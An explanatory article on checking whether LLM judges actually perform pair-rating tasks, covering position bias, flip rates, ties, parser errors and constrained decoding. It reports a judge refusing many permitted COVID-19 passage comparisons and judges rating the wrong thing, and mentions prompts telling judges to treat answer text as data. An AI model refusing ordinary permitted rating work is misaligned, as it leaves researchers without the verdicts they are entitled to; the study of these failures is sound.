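# Compliance checks for language model evaluations: did the model perform the rating task?

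## Pair ratings and the assumption behind them

Researchers who evaluate language models often need thousands of ratings of model output, and human raters are slow and expensive, so they give the work to another language model, called the judge. In a pair rating, the judge receives two items and either chooses between them or scores them on a stated scale. Before counting the ratings, researchers run a compliance check to determine whether the judge performed the rating task at all or returned other text.

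Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) gave the practice its present form in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They showed GPT-4 pairs of chatbot answers and found that its choices matched human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans matched each other. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) write that model judges have since replaced human annotators in much of evaluation. Their benchmark, *JudgeSense*, tests whether a judge's verdicts stay the same when the wording changes.

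### From a prompt to a score

A pair rating that asks for a choice can be as short as this:

> Question: Why does bread rise?
> Answer A: Yeast in the dough gives off carbon dioxide, and the gluten traps it.
> Answer B: The heat of the oven makes the flour swell.
> Which answer is better? Reply with A or B only.

One that asks for a score on a scale can be shorter still:

> How similar are the concepts "river" and "road"? Reply with one whole number from 1 (not at all similar) to 7 (nearly the same).

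Suppose a researcher wants to compare chatbot X with chatbot Y on 100 questions, and X wrote the yeast answer. A script fills in the first prompt and sends it to the judge, which replies "A". A parser (the program or rule that turns a reply into a verdict) finds the letter, looks up which chatbot wrote that answer and credits X with a win. After 100 requests, X has 62 wins, and the researcher reports a win rate of 62%. The similarity prompt is processed the same way, except that the parser extracts a number and the researcher gets an average or a map of which concepts the judge rates as similar.

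The 62% is only a count of letters. The researcher reads it as the judge's preference between X and Y by assuming that each of the 100 replies was a judgment of its pair, but the calculation doesn't test that assumption. If the judge apologizes instead of choosing and the parser picks a letter out of the apology, that letter counts the same as one from a real judgment.

The assumption is often nearly true. In one of their tests, Zheng and colleagues found that between 0% and 3.8% of replies were in the wrong format, depending on the judge and the prompt. But the assumption can also fail badly. Bellibatlu and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, which of two passages about COVID-19 better answered a query. Of 1,000 requests, 583 produced a verdict. Another 249 produced a refusal, a reply in which the judge or its provider's filter declines to rate. The remaining 168 produced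 text in which the parser found no permitted answer. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none of the same prompts.

### Position bias, order swapping and ties

A judge that always returns a verdict may still respond to something other than the quality of the answers. It may have position bias, for example, which is a tendency to favour either the first or the second answer in the prompt, whatever the text. Zheng and colleagues give a clear case in which GPT-4 compared two answers about business etiquette in Japan. It rated the first answer as more detailed and preferred it. When they swapped the order, it rated the other answer, now first, as more detailed and preferred that one.

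To measure the bias, they sampled two similar answers to each question from GPT-3.5 and had three judges compare them in both orders. Claude-v1 favoured the first answer on 75% of the pairs, and GPT-4 did so on 30%. Even people could not always tell these answers apart, so the bias is probably smaller when one answer is clearly better.

The direction of the bias also varies, even for the same model. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, found that GPT-4o-mini gave most of its votes to the first-presented answer on 21 of 29 questions. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports the opposite bias on a set of summaries: of the 329 comparisons it classes as biased, GPT-4o-mini chose the second summary in both orders on 273. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 794 of 908. The first sample is small, but the two results together suggest that researchers need to measure a judge's bias on their own pairs with their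 own prompt, rather than subtract a figure reported in another paper.

The usual way to get it is order swapping, which means submitting every pair twice, once in each order. In the second submission of the bread pair, the oven answer is A and the yeast answer is B. A judge that still prefers the yeast answer must now reply "B". If it replies "A" both times, its verdict has flipped from the yeast answer to the oven answer.

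The flip rate is the share of pairs on which this happens. Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (2026), in *Will the Judge Flip?*, write it as

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[c_{AB}^{(i)} \neq c_{BA}^{(i)}\right]$$

where $c_{AB}$ is the answer that the judge chose in the original order, $c_{BA}$ is the answer it chose after the swap, and the bracket counts 1 when they differ and 0 when they agree. Both terms name the answer itself and not the slot it stood in. A judge that always took the first slot would have a flip rate of 1, and one that tossed a fair coin each time would land near 0.5.

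Shaik and colleagues ran four small open-weight judges on 534 pairs from JudgeBench, a benchmark for testing judges, and measured flip rates from 0.315 to 0.504. The formula needs two verdicts per pair, so they used only the pairs, out of 620, on which all four judges produced a usable reply in both orders. When they repeated 100 of the pairs in the same order, with the randomness of generation switched off, no verdict changed, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of them. This suggests that the flips came from the change in order rather than from unstable answers.

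Flip rates from different papers are hard to compare. Qwen3-4B, one of the four judges, flipped on 31.5% of the JudgeBench pairs and on 17.2% of the pairs from another benchmark, MT-Bench. Some researchers instead report the percentage of pairs that did not flip and call it consistency. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports a consistency of 83.36% for the same model when it answers directly and 91.27% when it reasons first. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports inconsistency rates from 25.3% to 76.2% for three judges, but it counts any difference in outcome between the two orders. If a judge may declare ties, this includes a win in one order and a tie in the other.

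A tie is an outcome in which neither item wins, and it can arise in two ways. The default prompt of Zheng and colleagues lets the judge declare one, with a third code beside those for A and B. They also create ties themselves: an answer wins only if the judge prefers it in both orders, and a pair with conflicting verdicts becomes a tie. In that second case the judge never found the answers equal. It found each of them better once. (Their alternative is to assign the positions at random and let the bias average out over many pairs.)

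The similarity prompt produces a rating instead of a winner, so the researcher asks about "road" and "river" again in the reverse order and compares the two ratings, for example a 5 and a 3.

### Judgment drift

Judgment drift is a real change in how the judge rates the same pairs under the same instruction. Researchers claim it in several kinds of comparison, probably most often between an old and a new model version.

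Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had successive versions of commercial models review the same conference submissions on a scale from 1 to 4. The models rated single papers, but the same design applies directly to pairs, with the items held fixed and the scores compared across judges. On 183 submissions, the share of papers rated 3 or 4 fell by 52 percentage points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 5.5. When the same version was run again on a smaller sample, only one paper crossed the line between 2 and 3 for either model, so chance variation cannot explain a drop of that size. When Guo replaced each missing or excluded review with the least favourable rating, the smallest gap between versions was still 38 points.

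*Who Drifted* (2026) points out that a provider can change the prompt or policy behind its service without telling anyone, and the judge's scores may shift as a result.

Laboratories can also use pair ratings to study the effect of fine-tuning. They have a model rate the same pairs of concepts before and after fine-tuning, and interpret a difference in the similarity scores as a change in how the model relates those concepts.

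Others compare two wordings of one prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues did this with 25 judges, and subtracted each judge's disagreement with itself when given identical wording twice. The remaining loss of agreement was about 18 percentage points on a task with a five-point scale and about 3 points on choosing between two passages. This loss is drift only if both wordings require the same judgment, which the researchers treat as an assumption they have not independently tested.

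The last comparison is within a conversation. The judge rates a pair in a fresh session and again after many turns about other things, and the researcher checks whether those turns have shifted its standards.

In each of these comparisons, the researcher observes a difference between two sets of recorded scores. Drift could explain the difference, but so could the judge performing the task more often in one condition than in the other.

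### Compliance, accuracy and obedience

Compliance here means performing the requested rating task, even if the verdict is wrong. A judge that replies "B" to the bread prompt has rated a bad explanation above a good one, but it has still complied.

When Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4 grade answers to ten mathematics questions, it accepted an incorrect answer as correct in 14 of 20 trials with the default prompt. The number fell to 3 when they supplied a reference solution. A compliance check would have passed all of these incorrect verdicts, as long as GPT-4 stated them in the requested form.

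A judge can comply perfectly and still give useless scores. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had the model Mistral-Small 3.2 score research proposals. In their audit, all 252 replies parsed and the written justifications were specific to each proposal, yet 93% of the scores fell on a single value. The judge had read the proposals, but its scores hardly distinguished one from another. Counting valid replies would not reveal this failure of measurement.

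"Compliance" also has an unrelated meaning in AI safety, where it commonly means carrying out a harmful request, such as one for instructions to build a weapon. Safety researchers want a low compliance rate and count a refusal as a success, whereas in a rating task a refusal is a missing verdict, even when the model has a good reason to refuse. A judge that reads two answers to a dangerous question and correctly picks the one that declines to help has complied with the rating task without carrying out a harmful request. Readers who see a "compliance rate" of 95% in a paper on judges therefore need to check which meaning is intended before deciding whether the rate is good.

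### Four replies to one prompt

A carelessly written script for processing replies to the bread prompt might record the first capital A or B that stands alone as a word, or a tie if it finds neither.

| Reply | What the judge did | What the script records |
|---|---|---|
| "A" | Gave a verdict | A |
| "I'm sorry, but I can't compare these answers." | Refused | Tie |
| "A loaf rises because yeast feeds on sugar and gives off gas." | Answered the question inside the pair | A |
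| "Both answers are short. B is easy to picture, while A names the gas and explains what holds it in. Much depends on the reader." | Wrote an essay with no conclusion | B |

The script logs four results and no errors, but only the first result is a judgment. It logs A for the third because it counts the indefinite article as a rating. It logs B for the fourth because of the order in which the essay mentions the answers, although the essay contains, if anything, more points in favor of A.

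Some judges may rate the wrong thing and still return a correctly formatted verdict, which makes the error hard to catch. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) gave judges a question, reference answers and a dummy answer to grade, which was just "Yes" or "Sure". Some judges, notably Llama-2 70B, marked a significant number of these dummy answers as correct. The researchers suspect that the judge graded one of the reference answers instead, but say the cause needs further study.

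Replies like the essay are common enough that researchers plan for them. The parser in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* (2026) matches phrases such as "the answer is X" and ignores bare letters, because judges name both responses repeatedly while they reason. In one task of *Reasoning Under Uncertainty* (2025), many models implied an answer without stating it, so extracting answers by text pattern was unreliable.

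Sometimes the researcher's own settings cut off the model's conclusion. *SLMJury* (2026) describes judges that always reason before they answer. Under a limit of ten tokens (the word fragments in which a model writes), they reach the limit before giving a verdict.

The same errors can occur with the similarity prompt. A script that takes the first digit between 1 and 7 would turn "There are 2 ways to read this question" into a rating of 2, which would mark river and road as nearly unrelated.

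## What a compliance check tests

A complete compliance check answers four questions about each requested rating:

1. Did the judge reply?
2. Does the reply contain a permitted verdict?
3. Does the verdict answer the question in the prompt?
4. Does the verdict depend on the two items?

A script can check that the judge replied and gave a permitted verdict. Checking what the verdict is based on takes more work, because a bare "A" looks the same whether the judge compared the answers, rated the wrong quality or returns "A" to every prompt. Researchers therefore add test pairs whose right answer they already know. The results show how the judge tends to behave, but not whether any single verdict on a real pair is valid.

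### Replies and permitted verdicts

To test whether the judge replied, a script checks that some text arrived before the time limit and that the reply did not stop at the length limit. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) reports two failures of this kind with a model called Nemotron, one an empty reply that had hit the length limit and the other a request that timed out. The run ended after 320 of 512 planned requests, and the paper gives no success rates for the model. This test does not check content, so an apology or an off-topic essay would pass.

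The parser then checks the reply for a permitted verdict. A reply can fail this check even when the judge did rate. Usami and colleagues asked another model, Devstral Small 2, for a verdict in a fixed data format with nothing around it. All 612 requests returned complete text, but the parser rejected 211 replies because they wrapped the verdict in code-block markers. A person would presumably have found a choice in most of those replies. The parser rejected 188 of 306 replies under one wording of the prompt and 23 of 306 under another, although the wordings were meant to differ only in when to declare a tie.

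The opposite error is recording a permitted verdict when the model didn't rate the pair. For example, a poorly written script might record the "A" in "A loaf rises because yeast feeds on sugar" as a verdict.

### Verdicts on a different question

A judge can return a well-formed verdict without performing the rating task it was given. It may use a different scale, apply a different criterion, or carry out the task contained in the pair instead of rating the pair.

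The model's use of the scale is the easiest thing to check. If the prompt defines 7 as "nearly the same", the pair "river" and "river" should score 7, and "river" and "algebra" should score near 1. A judge that returns 1 and 7 for these pairs, in that order, has probably reversed the scale, and one that never goes above 5 may be using a five-point scale. Counting how many responses are valid numbers would not reveal either error.

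It is harder to detect when a judge does the task inside the pair instead of comparing the answers, and many researchers try to prevent this in the prompt. In *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025) tell their judges, "do not provide your own answers, simply judge the answers provided". Usami and colleagues put each answer between its own pair of tags and tell the judge to treat the text as data rather than as instructions. A researcher can also test for the error with pairs whose inner question is multiple choice. If the correct inner choice is B but the better answer is in slot A, a judge that keeps replying "B" may be answering the inner question. The researcher also needs pairs with the letters reversed, since a judge that favours the second slot would give the same replies.

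Researchers detect a wrong criterion by holding the requested quality fixed and varying something else. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) took answers to questions from HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts, and added source labels and similar citation-like display to a copy of each, without changing the substance. GPT-5.5 chose the labelled copy 85.8% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4.6 50.9% and DeepSeek V4-Flash 47.2%. The prompt simply asked for a preference, so the judges may not have been wrong to value visible sources. If it had asked only about correctness, the same verdicts would have meant that the judges were applying a different criterion from the one requested.

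A model's written justification is weak evidence that it performed the rating task. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025), in *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, warn that judges' outputs often appear coherent and plausible even when wrong.

### Schematic adherence

Many prompts give the judge a rubric with several criteria and also ask for an overall verdict. Feuer and colleagues measure how closely the overall verdict follows the ratings on the separate criteria, and call this schematic adherence.

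They used one benchmark, Arena-Hard Auto, which consists of 500 difficult user queries, and four judges. For each pair of answers, the judge rated correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict, all on a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". With the ratings converted to numbers from 1 to 5, they fitted a regression:

$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5}\beta_j f_{ij} + \epsilon_i$$

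Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the rating on criterion $j$, $\beta_j$ is the weight that the fit assigns to that criterion, and $\epsilon_i$ is what remains. The share of variation that the criteria explain is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (o_i - \hat{o}_i)^2}{\sum_i (o_i - \bar{o})^2}$$

where $\hat{o}_i$ is the verdict predicted by the regression and $\bar{o}$ is the average verdict. They also fitted a version with squares and products of the ratings, in case a judge combines criteria in a less simple way, and kept the higher $R^2$ as the adherence score. The unexplained share is $1 - R^2$.

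| Judge | Overall verdict not explained by the criteria |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not follow the rubric they receive. The criteria seem unlikely to have had much influence on DeepSeek-R1-32B's overall verdicts. But the figures probably overstate the problem.

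The judge is prompted to weight the criteria to suit each task. A judge that gives most weight to correctness in a mathematics answer and to style in a poem is therefore following its instructions, but a regression with one set of weights for every question can't fit both.

When the researchers could not extract a rating, they recorded "no preference". This happened for 0.06% of GPT-4o-mini's ratings and for between 7.9% and 40.2% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's, depending on the setup. If the script found the overall verdict but missed the criteria ratings, or the reverse, the filled-in value would weaken the relationship between them. Some apparent disregard for the rubric may therefore be due to missing ratings.

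A high score is also ambiguous, because a judge could form one general impression of each answer and use it to rate all five criteria, and the regression would then fit almost perfectly. This is a real possibility, since the rank correlations between most criteria were above 0.93.

### Planted pairs, order swaps and constant answers

A judge that ignores the items can still return verdicts on the stated scale. The most direct test of whether it reads them is a planted pair, such as the bread pair, in which one answer is obviously better. A judge that reads the items should nearly always get such pairs right.

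The better answer has to appear in each slot equally often. If it were always in slot A, a judge that replies "A" to everything would score 100%. It also has to be balanced across any other condition in the study. Bellibatlu and colleagues made a mistake of this kind while building their benchmark. They rotated the prompt wordings in step with the alternation of correct and incorrect answers, so the labels split 75 to 25 under two of the wordings. A judge that always gave the same answer would have appeared to respond strongly to the wording.

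Order swapping tests the same dependence without known answers. Suppose a judge ignores position and, in each order, independently chooses answer X over answer Y with probability $p$. The verdict reverses when it chooses X once and Y once:

$$P(\text{reversal}) = 2p(1-p) \leq \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The expected flip rate is highest at $p = \tfrac{1}{2}$, when the judge has no preference, so random indecision about the content cannot push it above 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of 9,312 judgments, reports a flip rate of 55.4% across judges from four open-weight families, so position must have decided some of those verdicts.

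Repeating the same prompt in the same order is no substitute, as Shaik and colleagues' repeat runs showed. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) collected 541,000 judgments from 21 models and report in *Reliability without Validity* that high repeatability often hides severe position bias.

An identical pair contains the same text twice. If the prompt allows ties, the judge should declare one, and any winner it picks cannot come from a difference between the answers. The remaining test counts how often each verdict occurs. If nearly all the verdicts on a varied set of pairs are the same letter or number, the judge may be giving that answer regardless of the pair.

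No single test is enough. The table works out how four artificial judges, none of which assesses quality, would do on each.

| Habit | Planted pairs, balanced by slot | Order swap | Identical pairs, ties allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" | 50% right | Every verdict flips | Always picks a winner |
| Always "tie" | 0% right | No flips | Always ties |
| Tosses a coin between A and B | About 50% right | About half flip | Always picks a winner |
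| Picks the longer answer, or ties if equal | Depends on which answers are longer | No flips | Always ties |

The judge that always ties passes the order swap and the identical pairs, and fails only the planted pairs. The judge that measures length can pass all three checks if the better planted answers are also longer. On the similarity task, a judge that always returns 4 would pass the order swap, because its rating wouldn't change when "river" and "road" change places, but it would fail the identical pair "river" and "river".

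Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) formalize this point in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They define invariance as the probability that a verdict stays the same after an edit that should not affect it, and sensitivity as the probability that it changes after an edit that should. A judge that always gives the same verdict has an invariance of 1 and a sensitivity of 0. They tested seven real judges on deciding whether a scientific claim goes beyond its evidence, with human annotators determining which edits mattered. When compared at similar levels of invariance, the judges averaged 0.945 for invariance and 0.319 for sensitivity, so researchers who measured only invariance would have thought them excellent.

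A verdict should also depend only on the two items and the instructions. Usami and colleagues tested this with 32 pairs of equivalent computer programs by adding a third program and telling the judge it could not win. The third program changed the verdicts of one model, Qwen3.8, on 7 pairs, and never changed those of another, gpt-oss. But on pairs with a real difference, it slightly improved Qwen3.8's choices, so surrounding text does not always do harm.

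### Measurements on identical pairs

Usami and colleagues use the term "dark current" for a judge's preference between two answers that give it no basis for choosing. The name comes from the small signal that a light detector produces in complete darkness. The researchers sent three open-weight judges 40 requests with two empty answers, 40 with two answers made of blank spaces and 40 with two copies of a real answer. The prompt allowed ties.

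All three judges declared a tie in all 40 comparisons of a real answer with its copy. Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B also declared ties on the blanks, but Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in all 80 blank requests. An earlier version of the paper combined the three groups of requests and reported a dark current of 66.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. Readers could take this to mean that the model picks a winner between identical answers two times in three, but it did so only when the answers were blank. The 80 blank requests also repeated a single prompt for each kind of blank, so they are weak evidence of how often the problem would occur elsewhere.

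In a later experiment, the researchers paired answers from RewardBench 2, a public collection of better and worse answers to the same prompts, with exact copies of themselves. Two Qwen judges picked no winner on 102 of these identical pairs. Even a perfect result on that many pairs is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a judge picking a winner up to about 2.9% of the time.

Identical pairs are an easy test because the model can readily recognise that the answers are the same. A harder test used 60 pairs in which both answers covered the same required points in different words, with each pair sent in both orders. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner every time, and on 58 of the 60 pairs it chose the same slot in both orders. Qwen2.5-14B picked a winner in 99.2% of requests. It chose the same answer in both orders on 45% of pairs and the same slot on 53%. Swapping the order exposes a preference for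 a slot, but a stable preference for one wording produces the same choice in both orders, so the two preferences need different remedies.

### Inability, bias and non-compliance

A judge can attempt the comparison and still give a wrong verdict on a planted pair. It may fail to detect the difference between the answers, or their order may decide a close comparison. Both are failures of judgment, which call for a better judge or a balanced design. If the judge never attempted the comparison, the cause is more likely to be the prompt or the parser.

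An easy control item helps to separate these explanations. It uses the same prompt, format and scale as the difficult pairs, but one answer is obviously better. A judge that passes the easy items and fails the difficult ones is evidently doing the task, so its failures are more likely to come from an inability to tell the difficult answers apart. If it passes the easy items only when the better answer is in slot A, the problem is position bias. If it fails them in both positions, non-compliance is a serious possibility, although a very weak judge could also fail them.

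Usami and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B with answers they wrote to ten tasks. Each task had five required points, and the answers in each pair differed by a known number of these points. With a gap of five, the model chose the better answer in all 20 requests. With a gap of one, it was right in 61 of 100. With no gap, it nearly always chose by position. Always replying with the same letter could not have produced the 20 correct choices, so the model looks like a weak judge that falls back on position when it can't tell which answer is better.

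In all ten pairs with a gap of five, however, the better answer was also four words shorter, so a judge that always chose the shorter answer would also have scored 100%. Easy controls need to be balanced for length as well as slot, or a judge may pass them without assessing which answer is better.

The same caution applies to the low sensitivity that Chen and colleagues measured. All seven of their judges detected edits that extended a claim to new situations more often than edits that made it more confident, for example by removing "may". A judge that ignored the claims would not be expected to detect one kind of edit more often than the other, so the missed edits seem to reflect mostly an inability to detect them.

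Evaluators also have to mix easy controls in with the real pairs, because a judge might rate every control about bread and then refuse a pair about medicine, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did with many of the COVID-19 passages.

### What a strict tie rule removes and hides

Usami and colleagues tried to keep a judge model, Qwen2.5-32B, from favoring one of two equal answers by instructing it to declare more ties. Their strict prompt called for a tie whenever the answers differed only in wording, style, fluency, length or other surface form.

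| Pairs | Ordinary prompt | Strict prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same required points: picked a winner | 25.8% | 0% |
| Gap of one point: picked the better answer | 94% | 50% |
| Gap of one point: declared a tie | 6% | 50% |
| Gap of five points: picked the better answer | 100% | 100% |

The rule removed every false preference, but it also hid almost half of the small differences the judge had been able to detect. The judge never picked the worse answer in either condition, so accuracy calculated only on pairs where it picked a winner would be 100% both times. The easy pairs would show no loss either. The first version of the paper concluded that the strict prompt changed only the judge's threshold for declaring a tie, not its ability to distinguish answers. The revised version withdraws that claim.

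Zhao and colleagues found a similar loss in larger commercial models. They used 100 pairs in which both answers were correct but one left out or weakened a step in the supporting evidence. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the better answer 71.5% of the time under a prompt that put correctness first, and declared a tie on the rest. GPT-5.5 chose the better answer only 2% of the time under the strictest prompt. Yet accuracy stayed at or above 93% when one answer was plainly wrong.

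When a judge model calls two answers a tie, the verdict is correct if the answers have the same content, and reasonable if people can't agree on a winner either. It loses information if people clearly see a winner. This distinction is useful, but I would not count every tie of the last kind against the judge.

A judge that is told to put correctness first has some grounds for declaring a tie when both answers are correct. In that case the judge has complied with the prompt, and the problem is in what the prompt told it to judge.

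### "Equal" and "it depends"

Besides declaring a tie, a judge may give a neutral answer by replying that the choice depends on the circumstances. Researchers disagree about whether this reply counts as doing the task.

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, measured how often this happens. They asked 24 models to compare pairs drawn from 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy. In the forced version, the model had to choose one value. In the expanded version, it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". They then repeated both versions with concrete moral dilemmas, in which each action favoured different values. GPT-4o-mini sorted the replies into categories.

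When the models compared the values in the abstract and could answer neutrally, they did so between 48.2% and 100% of the time, depending on the model. The forced version allows only A or B, so a full set of answers can hide a lot of indifference or uncertainty.

Neutral answers such as "Depends" can reasonably count as compliant, because the prompt listed them as options, just as a seven-point scale includes a 4. They may also be the most accurate answers available, since whether privacy matters more than truthfulness depends on whose secret it is and who is asking. Mahajan and colleagues call "Depends" a valid stance on complex moral questions, but they leave neutral answers out of their rankings because a ranking requires a winner and a loser. That is a decision about how to analyse the answers, and it doesn't make the models non-compliant.

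When the prompt includes the instruction "Reply with A or B only", however, the task is to choose, and "it depends" is not a choice. A researcher who accepts that answer has changed the task after seeing the reply, and may do so more often for one model than for another. Also, a model that answers "Depends" to every item produces the same record as a model that never processed the items.

Identical pairs raise the strongest objection to this stricter reading. If a prompt demands a choice between two copies of the same answer, a judge that replies "These are the same" has compared them correctly, while one that replies "A" has followed the format but given a false answer. The prompt is badly designed for that pair, but "These are the same" still fails to perform the requested task. The researcher can record it as non-compliance and note that it contains a judgment, which keeps it distinct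 from refusals.

"Equal" and "it depends" also need different tests. Planted pairs can show that an answer of "equal" is wrong, because it is a claim about the pair. An answer of "it depends" implies that the prompt lacks information, which the researcher can add. If a model answers that the choice between privacy and truthfulness depends on the situation, it should choose one more often when the prompt describes a situation.

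The dilemmas in *Mind the Gap* come close to such a test. Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 mostly made a choice when given a concrete situation, while versions of an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model stayed neutral in nearly all the dilemmas. This doesn't prove that the Mistral models ignored the question, because some dilemmas may be too hard to settle even with the details. A dilemma with one plainly better action would help show whether they did.

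## Reading a verdict from the reply

Before a researcher can run any of these tests, software has to turn the judge's output into a verdict. It can search the judge's written reply, compare the probabilities of the permitted answers before the judge writes anything, or block every answer that the format forbids. The same judge can give different verdicts on the same pair depending on the method. If the judge hasn't rated the pair, a text search can find no verdict, while the other two methods usually record a letter anyway.

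### Three ways to obtain a verdict

A language model writes one token at a time. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Suppose a judge has just read the bread prompt, and these are its probabilities for the first token of the reply (the numbers are invented):

| First token | Probability |
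|---|---|
| "Both" | 0.60 |
| "The" | 0.24 |
| "A" | 0.12 |
| "B" | 0.04 |

If the software generates text, it will probably pick "Both" and continue until the judge stops or reaches the length limit. The judge might write, "Both answers are short, but only one explains what traps the gas. The better answer is A." A parser then searches this text for the verdict.

A first-token read gets a verdict without generating a reply. The software runs the model once, ignores "Both" and "The", and records A because A is more likely than B. This is a forced read, since the judge would have begun with something else. It takes far less compute than generating a reply, and it always returns a verdict. AlpacaEval 2.0, a public ranking of chatbots, calculates its main win rate from the probabilities of a single output token, according to *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*.

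Constrained decoding intervenes in the writing itself. As Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, describe it, the software does two things at each position. It sets the probability of every forbidden token to zero, and then it divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. If the format allows only A and B, the probability of A becomes

$$P_C(\text{A}) = \frac{P(\text{A})}{P(\text{A}) + P(\text{B})} = \frac{0.12}{0.12 + 0.04} = 0.75$$

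The denominator, 0.16, is the probability that the judge would have started its reply with a permitted verdict if its output were unconstrained. This is the most useful number in the calculation for a compliance check, but it doesn't appear in the result of the division. Unless the software saves it separately, the researcher sees only a fairly high normalized probability for A.

Researchers usually constrain a judge's reply with a schema, which lists the fields the reply must contain and the values allowed in each. The reply is normally in JSON, a standard data format. A schema might have a single "verdict" field that allows A, B or "tie", or it might put an "explanation" field before the verdict.

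| Method | Failures the researcher can see | Failures recorded as verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Generate and parse | Refusals, essays with no conclusion, replies cut off at the length limit | Stray words that the parser takes for a verdict |
| First-token read | None, unless the software also records the likeliest token overall | Refusals, and replies that would have reached a different verdict |
| Schema with the verdict first | Missing or cut-off replies | Refusals, and replies that would have reached a different verdict |
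| Schema with an explanation first | Missing or cut-off replies, and refusals if someone reads the explanations | Any verdict that follows a refusal or an undecided explanation |

### Parsers that match the wrong text

A parser can misread a clear verdict. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, used Claude Haiku 4.5 to grade the trivia answers of small models as CORRECT, INCORRECT, RETRACTED or UNCLEAR. Their parser looked first for the string "CORRECT", which "INCORRECT" also contains, so it recorded every incorrect verdict as correct.

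The researchers noticed the error from the totals. In the pilot run, the parser counted 190 correct verdicts, 10 retracted and none of the other two, which gave a model with 1.5 billion parameters an initial accuracy of 100%. They had already read transcripts in which the model settled on a wrong answer, so they knew that a count of zero incorrect verdicts had to be wrong. When they later screened a larger pool of questions, the same model got 46.6% right. They fixed the parser by matching whole words and testing for INCORRECT first. Because they had saved the transcripts, they could grade them again in minutes instead of repeating hours of generation.

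A script that searches for "tie" in a pair rating will also match "properties" and "qualities", and one that searches for a 1 on a ten-point scale will also match 10.

Checking for impossible totals is useful, but it catches only large errors, such as this bug, which erased an entire category. If a parser misread one verdict in twenty, the totals would look normal, and the researcher would notice only by comparing a sample of replies with the recorded verdicts.

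Matching whole words doesn't help when a reply mentions an answer in order to reject it. Aamir and Bin Adil give the example "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus", which a search for "Mars" would count as sticking with Mars. Compared with their judge's grades, this kind of search underestimated how often the two models abandoned correct answers, by about 18 percentage points for one model and 24 for the other. "A is not better than B" would cause the same problem in a pair rating.

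Researchers can make verdicts easier to parse by asking for them in a distinctive form. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) compares four forms. When asked, models with at least 1.5 billion parameters reliably put a verdict in double brackets or included a JSON object somewhere in the reply, but only a few consistently returned the object with nothing around it. A parser that searches the reply for the object will therefore accept many verdicts that a stricter parser rejects, probably including most of those that Devstral Small 2 wrapped in code-block markers.

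Another option is to try several rules in turn; *SLMJury* uses six. This should recover more verdicts, but each looser rule is also more likely to match a stray word.

### Replies that end before the verdict

When a judge explains its choice before stating it, the verdict is at the end of the reply, and a length limit can cut it off. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, encountered this problem while testing whether judges repeat their own verdicts. In one pilot, two judges compared two answers to each of 80 prompts, ten times in each order, and replied in free text. About 24% of the replies from Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to parse, compared with close to zero for Claude Haiku 4.5.

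The failed replies exceeded the limit of 4,096 tokens. An explanation of this kind normally takes a few hundred, so Ayyagari attributes the failures to a known fault in which a model repeats the same text until something stops it. The pilot also gave Gemini the smallest reasoning budget it accepts, 128 tokens, and a normal budget would probably have prevented the loops. The 24% figure comes from one unusual configuration, so I would not use it to predict how often Gemini 2.5 Pro fails elsewhere.

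The failures were spread unevenly across prompts. Most prompts kept at least nine of their ten verdicts, so the others must have lost more than a third of theirs on average for the overall loss to reach 24%. One prompt lost all ten in one of the orders. Ayyagari found no identifiable group of prompts that accounted for the losses, but a researcher who dropped the failed replies would still give some prompts much less weight than others.

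A higher token limit helps only if the judge is still working towards a verdict. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli gave judges a limit of 500 tokens and tried again with 1,500 when a reply contained no verdict. The second attempt produced a verdict in 95% of these cases for Qwen3-8B but only 54% for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, which often reached the new limit without concluding.

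### What the first token can mean

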